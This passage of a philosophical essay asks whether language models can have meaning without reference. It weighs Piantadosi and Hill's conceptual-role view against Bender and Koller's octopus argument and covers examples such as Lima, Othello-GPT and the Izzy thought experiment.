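One could also deny that meaning requires a connection to things. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) points out that "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine could exist. Even "postage stamp" seems to get its meaning mainly from other concepts. People pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. We could recognize a stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, because it would have the same role.

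Piantadosi and Hill think that a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts (its conceptual role), and that reference is an optional part of this role. The octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but it can have other parts. They think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts produced the text, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

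Corpus-level structure matters more on this view than on any of the others. The role of "Lima" includes being south of Quito, on the coast and a long flight from Oslo. A model that has learned these relations from many texts therefore has part of the word's meaning, even without any further connection to Peru.

City names are a hard case for the theory, though, because "Lima" is meant to refer to a city, whereas "justice" may not refer to anything in particular. "Bree" has the same sort of role in Tolkien's books, so roles alone can't explain why one map is about the Earth and the other isn't. Twin Earth raises the same difficulty, since "water" has the same role on both planets. Coelho Mollo and Millière object, much as Newman might have, that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, and that only some connection to the world could explain how we came to have one that suits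 it.

Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relations let one determine what a word refers to. This may be nearly true of the word "Lima", because the Earth's layout is so distinctive, but only for someone who already knows that the relations are distances and directions.

A model's representation of a board position has at least as strong a claim to be about its subject as a representation of a city does. The square E3 arguably has no meaning beyond its role in the game, so a model that has learned the whole game has missed nothing about it. A model that has learned from text where Lima is may still have learned nothing about how the city looks or sounds.

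### What Bender and Koller would accept

Bender and Koller require a system to learn what speakers intend, which is more demanding than reference. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they ask a different question, which is only whether a model's words stand in a relation to the world. Luke's word stands in the right relation to Peano even though Luke is mistaken about its history.

By Bender and Koller's standard, the octopus needs more than its map. It must also be able to relate "cliff" to what A means when she writes about the cliff. They argued that a learner can't reconstruct what speakers intend from form alone, because it needs some way to guess their intentions and test those guesses. A map that many messages fix together still comes from form, so a model's map of cities comes no closer to meeting the standard than an Othello board does just because it draws on the whole corpus.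 Othello-GPT's games are an odd case by this standard, because nobody meant anything by the moves.

Bender and Koller's conclusion applied only to training on form, and they made allowances for data that contain more. A collection of Java code might include unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. They accepted that a learner could conceivably learn what Java means from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, and they called this partial grounding. They made a similar concession for reading-comprehension data sets, which specify how pieces of text are related in meaning. They added that what a model had learned from form might help it learn meaning from such data, though it would not itself be meaning. Even by their standard, then, a corpus-level map could help a model learn meaning.

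Printed coordinates would presumably still count as form, but photographs labelled with place names would not. Accuracy ratings probably go beyond form too, since a rater compares an answer with what she knows about the world. If so, chatbots fine-tuned on such ratings fall partly outside the argument.

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen give a case that is harder to answer. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He eventually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say he has joined our speech community and is referring to things he has never perceived.

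Bender and Koller could reply that Izzy takes part in conversations, so he can test his guesses about what other people mean, whereas a model in training only reads. But then what the model lacks is interaction, and a system can interact through text alone. Once the octopus has cut the cable, it can test its guesses much as Izzy does, by sending A a walking time that doesn't fit its map and seeing whether she objects.
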